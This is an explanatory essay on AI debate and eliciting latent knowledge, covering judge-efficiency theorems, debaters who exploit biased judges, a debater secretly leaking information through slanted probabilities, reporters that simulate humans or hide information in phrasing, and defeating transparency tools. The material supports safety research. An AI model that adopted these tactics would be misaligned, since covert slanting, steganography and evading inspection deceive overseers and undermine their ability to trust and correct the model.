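Computer scientists proved around 1990 that a fast judge can verify anything in PSPACE without an opponent, by questioning a single, untrusted, all-powerful prover. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. Two competing provers can still convince the judge in that case, because each only has to lead the judge to a question for the black box.

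A result "relativises" if it still holds when all the parties gain access to the same black box. Irving and Simon Marshall argue in a 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*, that debate guarantees need this property. A guarantee that doesn't relativise may not apply to a debate that depends on human opinions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For example, in a computation with about a million (2²⁰) elementary operations, Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the location of that operation and one bit each for its two inputs and Alice's result, for a total of 23 bits.

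The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out the steps the judge would take to decide a long debate, and Bob points to a mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for any question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can reduce that number much further.

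That is encouraging for anyone paying for human time, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a bit. It also measures the judge's work only by the number of bits read. One bit might record whether a number is even, and another whether a research method is sound, which people will find much harder to check. In a debate that depends on human opinion, each opinion would have to count as one step, as it does in doubly-efficient debate.

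### Finding the honest strategy in training

A winning honest strategy is of little use if debaters don't learn it in training. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues designed their protocol so that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that honest play wins with overwhelming probability whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the earlier one holds on average. The new guarantee covers only problems that debaters can divide into parts without making the conclusion too sensitive to small errors. For those problems, they also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as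 a black box can do substantially better.

All these results assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop that assumption. Their debaters know only a set of possible judges and must work out from the verdicts which one they face. They never see the right answers. When the judge rules that an argument failed to prove a claim, the debaters have to learn whether the claim is false or the argument was poor.

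An opponent can do harm in this setting because a debater trying to win has no reason to choose arguments that reveal how the judge thinks. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which adversarial debaters never learn the right answers, while two debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that a theorem about perfect play against a known judge leaves out part of the problem, but they don't show how often real training would fail in this way.

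Lechner and colleagues also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. In debate, on some problems, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge.

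Irving and colleagues had also worried that two debaters might both become honest during training, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then be beaten by the first one that starts lying again. Developers could keep earlier versions of the debaters as opponents, though that isn't certain to prevent the cycle.

### Judges who can be swayed

Critics object that people respond to confidence, fluency and flattery as well as to evidence, and that strong debaters will learn to exploit this. In the tunnel example, suppose the judge wrongly distrusts photographs and sides with Bob in the last row. Bob will then always say that the load is taller than stated, so Alice has no winning opening and the true answer loses. One wrong verdict in four is enough to reverse the result because Bob chooses where the debate ends. A weak debater might never discover the judge's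 mistake, but a stronger one searches more widely and is more likely to find cases where the judge's verdict is wrong.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people suffer from belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The judge may also stick with a debater's emotionally powerful argument after the opponent has shown that another of that debater's points was misleading.

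Supporters of debate reply that the opponent is searching too, and can warn the judge about a trick. Short statements help because the opponent can object to each one before the next, and Irving and colleagues doubt that one sentence is enough to take over someone's mind. The PSPACE argument also suggests that a judge need not be perfect. Once the judge is competent enough, the main limit on debate is the debaters' ability. If people fall below that level, developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to better ones, train judges, or set aside the questions on which people judge badly.

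Cross-examination and doubly-efficient debate offer a stronger reply, because they change what the judge sees. A rater who only judges whether one caffeine study has a clear flaw never reads the debaters' speeches, so the debaters have far fewer chances to use rhetoric. But the rater can still be wrong about the study, and if most people share the error, a majority vote repeats it and the human oracle counts it as the truth. Irving and colleagues concede that optimal debaters would also try to influence the judge's biases, which helps the honest side only if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen. These methods therefore work best against persuasion that depends on length, tone or evasion, and worst against a false belief about the disputed step that nearly everyone holds.

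### What an honest winner can still choose

Even with a perfect judge, a winning debater has some freedom in how it argues. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that wants to win and also has a second aim that the judge doesn't know about. In one of their examples, the debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but it selects evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Nothing it says is false, and the verdict is correct.

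They also give a simple mathematical example. Suppose a list has four marked entries, three in one half and one in the other, and the task is to find any one of them. A random search returns an entry from the half with three, three times out of four. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but its location also gives information about which half has more. A debater that can choose where to look can control how much information the result carries.

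Holland and colleagues then study the protocol with reported probabilities. Debater A has a secret yes-or-no fact. A adds a small amount, Δ, to every honest probability if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150 times K, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that M answers yes. B has no grounds for a challenge, because each slant is smaller than the error the protocol tolerates. But over T steps, the information about the secret in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record almost fully reveals the secret. A larger Δ discloses more per step but makes B more likely to challenge and win.

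With K equal to 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after almost six million steps, so this leak matters mainly in very long debates. The theorems also cover only one way of slanting a debate, shifting every reported probability by the same amount. They don't measure how much a debater could slant a debate by choosing among whole arguments, as in the bridge example, which gives it much more freedom.

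As a partial remedy, B can also challenge A by claiming that A's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. The judge then checks the average error over those steps instead of a single error. Averaging cancels random errors but not a constant slant, so a longer window exposes smaller slants. Holland and colleagues prove that if the slant Δ is at least 1/(d√W), the slanting debater wins at most 1 time in 150, while a debater that reports honestly still wins at least three fifths of the time when M's answer is yes. A window of 256 steps can catch a slant of 1/(16d), and catching one a tenth that size takes a window a hundred times longer.

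The judge has to do the extra checking. A slant ten times smaller also needs a hundred times as many steps to leak the same amount, so to catch every slant that could leak much, the window must grow in proportion to the length of the debate. The judge's work then grows too, and doubly-efficient debate was attractive mainly because it avoided that growth. The check also detects only drift in one direction. A debater could slant its figures up and down in a prearranged pattern that keeps the average error near zero, and anyone who knew the pattern could still recover the secret.

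A more ordinary problem for the SmartVault's owner is that a debater can leave things out. Once it has won by showing that the noise in the picture repeats, it has no reason to add who took the diamond or what else the thief changed. The owner can hold further debates on those questions, but only if she thinks to ask them.

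## The view that debate needs access to the model's internals

A judge who hears only arguments cannot see how a debater arrived at them. If a direct translator and a human simulator make the same speech, the judge gives them the same verdict. Letting debaters cite evidence from inside the model might help, such as activity that occurs in the predictor's network when it has detected tampering.

In the SmartVault example, a debater that could only assert tampering lost, because it would have made the same accusation whether or not it was true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool for reading the predictor's internal state raises a flag in 90% of cases with tampering and 2% of cases without. A flag is then 45 times as likely after tampering, so it raises the judge's probability that the diamond is gone from 0.05 to 0.70. But if the tool misses the theft, the debater arguing "present"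 will show the judge the clean reading, which raises the probability that the diamond is present from 0.95 to about 0.995.

Developers can measure those percentages only on cases where people know whether anyone tampered with the camera. On those cases, a tool that detects only the tampering a person would recognise scores as well as one that detects every kind. Unless developers have some reason besides the score to trust the tool, they therefore face the same problem they had in telling a translator from a simulator.

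### Debaters with transparency tools

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a form of debate with three parts:

1. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, which learns by debating itself before a human judge.
2. Each debater may cross-examine earlier copies of the other, and the judge sees the answers.
3. Each debater also gets transparency tools, which analyse what happens inside a network. Alice can inspect Bob as he was at any earlier point in the debate, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous reasoning.

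Hubinger was writing before the ELK report about a different danger, a model that pursues some other goal and behaves well only to get through training. A human simulator may compute what a person would conclude without any plan to mislead, and an inspector looking for such a plan would then find nothing. To help with ELK, Alice would have to show that Bob's network represents the theft and that his answer ignores it.

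Hubinger has doubts about the scheme even for its original purpose. Alice chooses which position to defend, and Bob must defend the next most probable one, whether or not he believes it. Bob's network may therefore show signs of insincerity in an ordinary debate. Developers need a condition that permits this insincerity but still rules out dangerous deception. Hubinger suggests requiring debaters to care only about the current debate, but thinks this might be hard to enforce.

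The debaters also have to learn how to inspect a network, what to look for, and that inspecting one is a way to win. They seem to need deceptive models to practise catching them, but the developers are trying not to create such models.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger warns that transparency tools may fail against a model that actively tries to trick them, and expects developers will have to build the checks into training before deception appears. Debate with transparency tools does build them into training, but it also rewards Bob for having internals that Alice can't read or can't explain to a judge.

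The explanation matters because a raw reading means little to the judge. Alice might say a certain unit in Bob's network stands for tampering, and Bob might say it stands for a change in lighting. The judge can't settle this by looking at the unit. She could ask to see how it responds to footage of known tampering, or have someone alter it and see which of Bob's answers change. Debaters with good tools could propose such tests, but the judge would still need some assurance that they work on a theft nobody understands.

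### Reporters that debate one another

Another proposal, which its supporters designed for ELK, connects several reporters to the same predictor and has them debate how it reached its forecast. The developers first draw a diagram of the environment, with arrows from causes to effects. Each reporter then learns for itself how each cause produces its effects, which lets it answer "counterfactual" questions, such as what the camera would have shown if the alarm had been off. The debate goes like this:

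1. Each reporter receives the sensor data, information about the predictor's internal state, the question and the other reporters' arguments.
2. The reporters take opposing positions on how much a particular internal feature matters to the forecast.
3. Their arguments produce a revised internal state, which encodes how important each feature is.
4. The predictor makes a new forecast from the revised state.
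5. The judge compares the new forecast, the original forecast and what really happened, then rewards the reporters.

The judge can therefore see what a claim about the predictor's internals implies for the predictor's forecast. In the SmartVault, however, the record of what happened is usually the video, which is false after a successful theft.

Supporters expect this game to favour direct translators because translators all read the same thing. Each simulator has to build its own model of human judgement, and these models should differ because simulators start from different random settings and compete for reward. Developers could increase the difference by showing reporters only the later layers of the predictor, which hold its more abstract conclusions. A simulator would then get less help from the predictor's own computation. A simulator also has to choose a false story and keep it consistent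 under questioning from all the others, while a translator only has to look up the answer.

An example shows the kind of inconsistency an opponent could expose. Suppose a plan leaves the diamond safe 1% of the time. Flipping one bit in the vault's memory doesn't change that, but has a 50% chance of making the camera show a safe diamond whether or not it is safe. With the bit flipped, the camera shows a safe diamond about 51% of the time. A direct translator reports that the diamond is safe in 1% of cases and that the camera has been corrupted in 50%.

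A simulator infers what happened from the picture. When the picture shows a diamond, it must say either that the diamond is safe or that the camera is wrong. If it says "safe" in 30 of the 51 cases, flipping the bit appears to raise the diamond's chance of survival from 1% to 30%, and an opponent can ask how a bit in a computer's memory protects a diamond. The simulator can avoid this objection by saying "safe" in only 1 of the 51 cases. It then reports corruption about as often as it occurs, so in this example the objection does move the simulator towards the truth.

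Supporters would also penalise reporters for the computing time they use, since simulators have more objections to answer. They acknowledge that this may not be enough. Suppose that answering counterfactual questions, meeting objections and agreeing on a common false story each multiply a simulator's computing time by ten. If simulators initially need 10²⁰ times less computing time than translators, they would still need 10¹⁷ times less.

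### Do simulators disagree?

All the reporters learn from the same people's labels, so they have the same target. Two simulators with the same model of those people will agree whenever that model gives a definite answer. After an undetectable theft, both say the diamond is present. Competition doesn't prevent this, just as two lawyers on opposite sides may have the same opinion of the jury. Supporters accept that if the simulators' models of people become nearly identical, the debate is no better than training a single reporter.

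Simulators might still disagree where people are unsure. We can calculate how much they would disagree in the Alignment Research Center's random-seed counterexample, where a simulator uses the predictor's internal state to pick one of the worlds consistent with the video. Suppose a person who watched an uneventful video would think there was a 5% chance that a theft had happened and the picture had been faked. The simulator converts the predictor's state into a number between 0 and 1 by some arbitrary rule and reports a theft if the number is below 0.05, whether or not a theft took place.

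| Two reporters watching quiet videos | How often they agree about the diamond |
|---|---|
| Direct translators | Always |
| Simulators that give the person's likeliest answer | Always |
| Random-seed simulators with unrelated rules | About 90.5% of the time |
| Random-seed simulators with the same rule | Always |

Comparing reporters detects simulators only if they use unrelated rules. Reporters that start from different random settings have little reason to arrive at the same rule, but copies of one network would share a rule, and training that rewarded agreement could produce a shared one. The Alignment Research Center makes the related point that training many reporters and keeping those that agree can help only if some are already direct translators, and producing even one translator would solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce a particular kind of simulator, selecting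 reporters that agree will tend to keep that kind.

Counterfactual questions are harder for a simulator, but the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that could still pass them. In the proposal it was considering, developers find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter alter one answer. They then rerun the rest of the computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A reporter can pass this check by monitoring one small part of the predictor. If that part is normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If it has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of an imagined case and gives the answers a person would give about that case. Altering this part takes less change than rewriting the predictor's representation of the vault, so the developers' search selects it.

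Another way to expose random answers is to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. A reporter could defeat a simple version of this by hiding information in its phrasing. If the developers strip out the phrasing and require consistent answers, it could still hide information in its answers to questions that observation can't settle, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter would use this last trick, and awarded prizes to proposals that only such a trick could defeat. These counterexamples describe what training might produce in the worst case, without estimating how likely it is.

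Access to the predictor would also let a debater compare neighbouring cases. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the undisturbed room, each time taking half as long as the time before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "present". An opponent could point out that the answer changed completely although the predictor's internal state hardly changed. But this works only if similar situations have similar internal states. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like sentences, a tiny change to its internal state, such as inserting the equivalent of "not", can represent a large change in the world.

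### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Debaters can cite a model's internals only if somebody can translate them into human concepts. Chess is a good test of this because people have spent centuries naming its concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. A model can therefore arrive at some human concepts without copying people.

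Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that produce its stronger play. They interpret this as a drift towards representations alien to people, but the deeper layers may still hold the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

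Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction, v, in the network's space of internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. Write z⁺ₜ for its internal activity t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total size of entries that satisfies

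v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

The preferred continuation then has at least as much of this quality as the worse one at every step. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero avoids.

They searched for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered the results. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on examples. This student had to improve on examples it had not seen. The rule for choosing the student removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test required AlphaZero's games to account for a concept better than human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

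Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
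|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small. They also can't rule out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions primed the players to look for stranger moves in general.

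In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into moving a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The players understood such plans when they saw them, though one called an idea in another puzzle "not natural".

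The study is evidence against the strongest version of ontology mismatch, in which people can't acquire a model's unfamiliar concepts at all. But it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, and many of the concepts they dropped may have been familiar or specific to a single position. The grandmasters were also much better prepared than a typical judge would be.

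The players learned the network's concepts from worked examples, with no verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept in words but warn that the description may miss much of it. A debater could teach a judge the same way if the debate were long enough. But the chess players had good reason to trust AlphaZero's solutions, while in a debate about the vault, a dishonest debater could also supply examples, with false answers.

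### The words inside a language model

Debaters could more easily cite a model's internals if the model already represented much of its reasoning in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations of this kind. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations with human thought, noting that people can describe a plan they are making but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

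The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a pattern of internal activity disposes the model to say. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in its activity, h, affects the final layer at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and applying the usual last step gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. High-scoring words are those the model is ready to use, now or later. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of the activity that a few such words, usually at most 25, can account for.

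In one experiment, they asked a model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then took fuller representations of many concepts, obtained without the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping only that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

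The same words also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Over 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the step did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. A debater could propose this kind of test to a judge, because the prediction and the result are both in plain words.

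Some knowledge, however, affects the model's behaviour without passing through the J-space. The researchers showed a model text with lines of a fixed width. When they asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and changing the numbers in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked it to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers and the same change had no effect. The model used the line length in both tasks, and asking about it was enough to bring it into the J-space. This is encouraging for elicitation, because a direct question can bring out information that the model was using outside the J-space.

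Much of the activity outside the J-space tracks grammar and other bookkeeping, so the J-space's small size doesn't mean that more than 90% of what a model knows can't be put into words. When the researchers heavily suppressed the J-space, accuracy on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

The study provides less evidence about concepts that people lack. The lens scores only entries in the model's vocabulary, so in its basic form it cannot display a concept that has no single word. An absent word is also hard to interpret. For example, swaps often failed with small numbers, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model calculates with them outside the J-space or represents them there in a form the lens misses. Claude also learned from human writing, which encourages reasoning that stays close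 to human words, while training a predictor on camera footage would not.

In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which Hubinger's debaters could use as evidence against an opponent. But training can change what the lens shows. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its J-space even without an interruption, and its behaviour improved. Debate training also shapes what a model tends to say, so it might change these readings, for better or worse.

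### A representation need not be a belief

When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". The model was representing an orange, but it didn't believe there was one in the painting. Similarly, a debater that finds "diamond stolen" inside an opponent or a predictor hasn't shown that the network accepts that claim, because a network can represent a claim for many other reasons.

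A predictor that guards a vault has to anticipate what others will do, so it may represent what the thief believes, what the guard believes and what another AI with the same sensors would conclude. Some of these will nearly always match the predictor's own conclusions on the cases people can label. A reporter could learn to read the guard's beliefs, do well in training, and then report that the diamond is safe when only the guard believes it is. The predictor might also contain several specialised parts that reach different conclusions, which it combines into an overall view. A reporter that read only the part that is usually right would fail when the overall view differed from that part's conclusion.

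Debate might help here, because Bob can reply that Alice has found the thief's plan rather than a fact about the vault. The two could then agree to alter the representation and see which of the predictor's expectations change. If only its expectation of where the thief will go next changes, the representation is probably a model of the thief. If its expectation of what an inspector would find on the pedestal changes, the representation looks more like the predictor's own belief.

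The predictor may hold some beliefs without storing them anywhere in particular. A reporter may have to infer these beliefs, much as film viewers infer how much time has passed between two scenes, and it could guess wrong. No experiment on a single representation would expose this error, because the error is in how the reporter infers the beliefs.

### A mapping that makes the teacher right

A reporter that takes all its answers from the predictor's internals can still interpret those internals wrongly. Training searches for a mapping from human words to the predictor's internal states under which the teacher's answers are "true". A large network allows many such mappings, and some connect "diamond" with something unrelated to diamonds.

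Suppose people have labelled ten videos "present" or "gone", and the predictor has a thousand features that have nothing to do with the diamond and are each on or off at random. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about one of the thousand will match by luck. If the reporter may also use rules such as "exactly one of these two features is on", it has about half a million more candidates, and nearly 500 of them will match.

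Developers can quickly eliminate lucky matches by adding more labels, and they can favour simple mappings. Neither step eliminates a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then finds an interpretation of the internals that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians have methods for constructing one. A reporter that did something similar would be a human simulator that could justify each answer by pointing to the predictor. In a debate, its opponent could object that the interpretation is contrived, but the judge would need a way to tell a contrived interpretation from an honest but complicated one.

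One suggested remedy is to train reporters on labels from specialists in explaining networks, who would identify what each part of the predictor does. A reporter would then get no reward for choosing whatever interpretation suits the teacher. Supporters of this approach would start early in the predictor's training, when the network is simpler, and follow each concept as it develops, much as tracing a name's history helps to establish what it refers to.

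The Alignment Research Center found a problem with a similar plan to update a reporter gradually as the predictor grows. The predictor may develop a completely new way of forecasting and give it little weight at first. A direct translator has to learn to interpret the new method from scratch, even while it barely affects the predictions, whereas a human simulator is easier to add. The result could be a reporter that translates whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a person for everything else.

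## Whether true answers can be broken into steps a judge can check

A debater that reads the predictor correctly still has to turn what it finds into an argument, and the judge has to check at least part of that argument. Defenders of debate expect this to be possible for most true answers, but critics doubt it, especially for the kind of knowledge that ELK is about.

The disagreement came up in an online discussion of the SmartVault. One participant proposed giving the owner two "barristers", AI systems that present evidence and reasoning, one to persuade her to approve the vault's plan and the other to persuade her to reject it. The participant thought the hidden facts in the ELK examples were simple. If a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the owner would change her mind as soon as she knew, and the barrister opposing the plan has a strong incentive to tell her.

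A reply disputed that the facts are so simple. The predictor's Bayes net might work "just because". A barrister who relied on it would have to show both that the net describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is in the room. The only support for the first claim might be a long record of accurate forecasts. According to the reply, debate can't really handle this kind of knowledge.

The exchange also showed how the barristers' job differs from the reporter's. Barristers choose which pages of an enormous computation to show the owner. She may need only one page to judge the situation correctly, but there may be no short proof that it is the right one, and other pages might lead her to the opposite conclusion. In ELK, the owner chooses the page by asking about anything she knows how to ask about, and the reporter must describe what the predictor represents there instead of inventing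 something. A barrister could protect the diamond by showing her something irrelevant that makes her reject a bad plan, but this would not solve ELK.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the physics debates at OpenAI, described a similar gap in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. She said debate works badly, or at least very inefficiently, when a model's only reason for an answer is that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data and seems plausible. She couldn't see how a judge would check this without going through the data, and nobody can do that each time such a claim comes up.

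### Obfuscated arguments

An argument may be too long to debate even when people can read every step. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a hundred-step argument. Only one step is false, but the conclusion depends on all of them. The judge can check any single step. Bob knows the answer is false, so he knows some step is wrong, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. Barnes and Christiano described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, after human debaters had run into them.

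Bob has to guess, and 99 times out of 100 the judge finds nothing wrong with the step he picks. The judge would also find nothing wrong if Alice's answer were true and all 100 steps were sound. If a sound argument and one with a single flawed step were equally likely beforehand, checking one step and finding no flaw raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 50.25%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check 89 steps without finding a flaw, and debate was supposed to save the judge that kind of work.

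One line of argument can therefore stand for the whole tree only if the critic can find the flaws. When Bob finds no flaw in Alice's argument, the judge can trust the rest of it only if Bob would have found any flaw that was there. In the prime-counting example, he always could.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) retell an example in which one debater, Bob, knows that his opponent's claim is false but can't show which step is wrong. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. To refute her, Bob must name a range that does, then a smaller range within it, and so on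 until he has found the factor itself. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for such large numbers, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that.

### Rejecting whatever the judge can't follow

The person who proposed the barristers suggested that the owner could disbelieve any argument too obscure for her. That would stop Alice, but Bob may need a long argument too. His evidence is the result of the Miller-Rabin test, and a judge who has never heard of it would want a proof that it works. If she can't follow that proof either, she rejects both sides and learns nothing.

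The judge can't see how the two arguments differ. If somebody slipped an error into the proof, debaters who understood the mathematics could quickly find it. In the other argument, Alice is wrong about one range, but neither debater can find which. Barnes and Christiano needed a way to tell these two kinds of long argument apart. Rejecting both is easy and keeps out false answers, a property called "soundness". But it gives up "completeness", the property that a debater with the true answer can win by defending it honestly.

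In the SmartVault example, the effect of rejecting obscure arguments depends on who has to prove their case. If the owner assumes that the diamond is safe until somebody shows otherwise, the transistor attack succeeds. If she refuses every plan until somebody proves it safe, the attack fails, but she also refuses good plans whose safety nobody can explain briefly. Owners would be under pressure to skip this check, because they could then use those plans.

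*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists three things debate needs before its rewards reliably favour the behaviour developers want: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues relieve Bob of having to find the flaw. In their protocol, Alice is the "prover", who makes claims and supports them. Bob is the "estimator", who only says how probable the claims are. It works as follows:

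1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
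5. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule converts the results into a verdict on the main claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse, and if she said "about right", it is zero. Bob gets the negative of her reward.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 on it.
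7. In the final round, a person judges the evidence for the chosen subclaim, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

If Bob starts with a wrong probability, he can keep defending it until a person contradicts him, or he can switch to honest estimates partway through. Alice gains either way, because step 5 rewards her for predicting the direction of the switch. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so what she wins when Bob is caught can outweigh her earlier losses.

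In the hundred-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice must pick a step and bet against that figure. If she bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average, her obfuscated argument earns her nothing.

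Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing a colleague's code. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts each test a little.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Bob can make the same estimates when all hundred steps are true. Alice then gains 0.01 whichever step she picks, which is hardly better than the liar's zero. To protect honest provers, the theorem requires their arguments to be "stable". Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed from the truth, in any combination. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

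probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that the conclusion can still hold if some parts of the argument are wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug find it effective, and 60 out of 90 do. Bob can overturn the majority only by rejecting 15 of the 60. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly across the 60, he has to give each one a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In the hundred-step argument, a 1 in 100 chance of error at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100.

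The next table shows what Alice earns on average in invented cases with one round of subclaims. The stakes depend on the ρ the protocol is designed for. For ρ = 4, they are 1/16 on Alice's opening answer, 1/4 on the consistency check and 1 on the human judgement.

| Alice's argument | Her reward if Bob accepts her claim | Her reward if Bob denies it |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, supported by 60 of 90 studies | 0.06 | 0.25 |
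| True claim, supported by a hundred sound steps | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| False claim, with one false step that nobody can find | 0.07 | 0 |

Bob wants Alice's reward to be low, so he accepts the claim about the drug but denies both hundred-step claims, including the true one. Designing the protocol for ρ = 100 would give him an incentive to accept the true one, but the reward for an honest opening answer would fall to 1/10,000, which is a very weak training signal.

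The definition also affects the two barristers differently. Suppose the barrister opposing the plan claims that it exploits at least one of the hundred camera vulnerabilities in the ELK report. A single demonstration is enough, whatever the doubts about the other ninety-nine, so ρ is 1. The barrister defending the plan claims that it exploits none of them, and a mistake in any of the hundred checks would overturn that, so ρ is 100. A sturdier defence might rest on many separate measurements of the diamond and would fail only if most of them were wrong at once, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the instruments.

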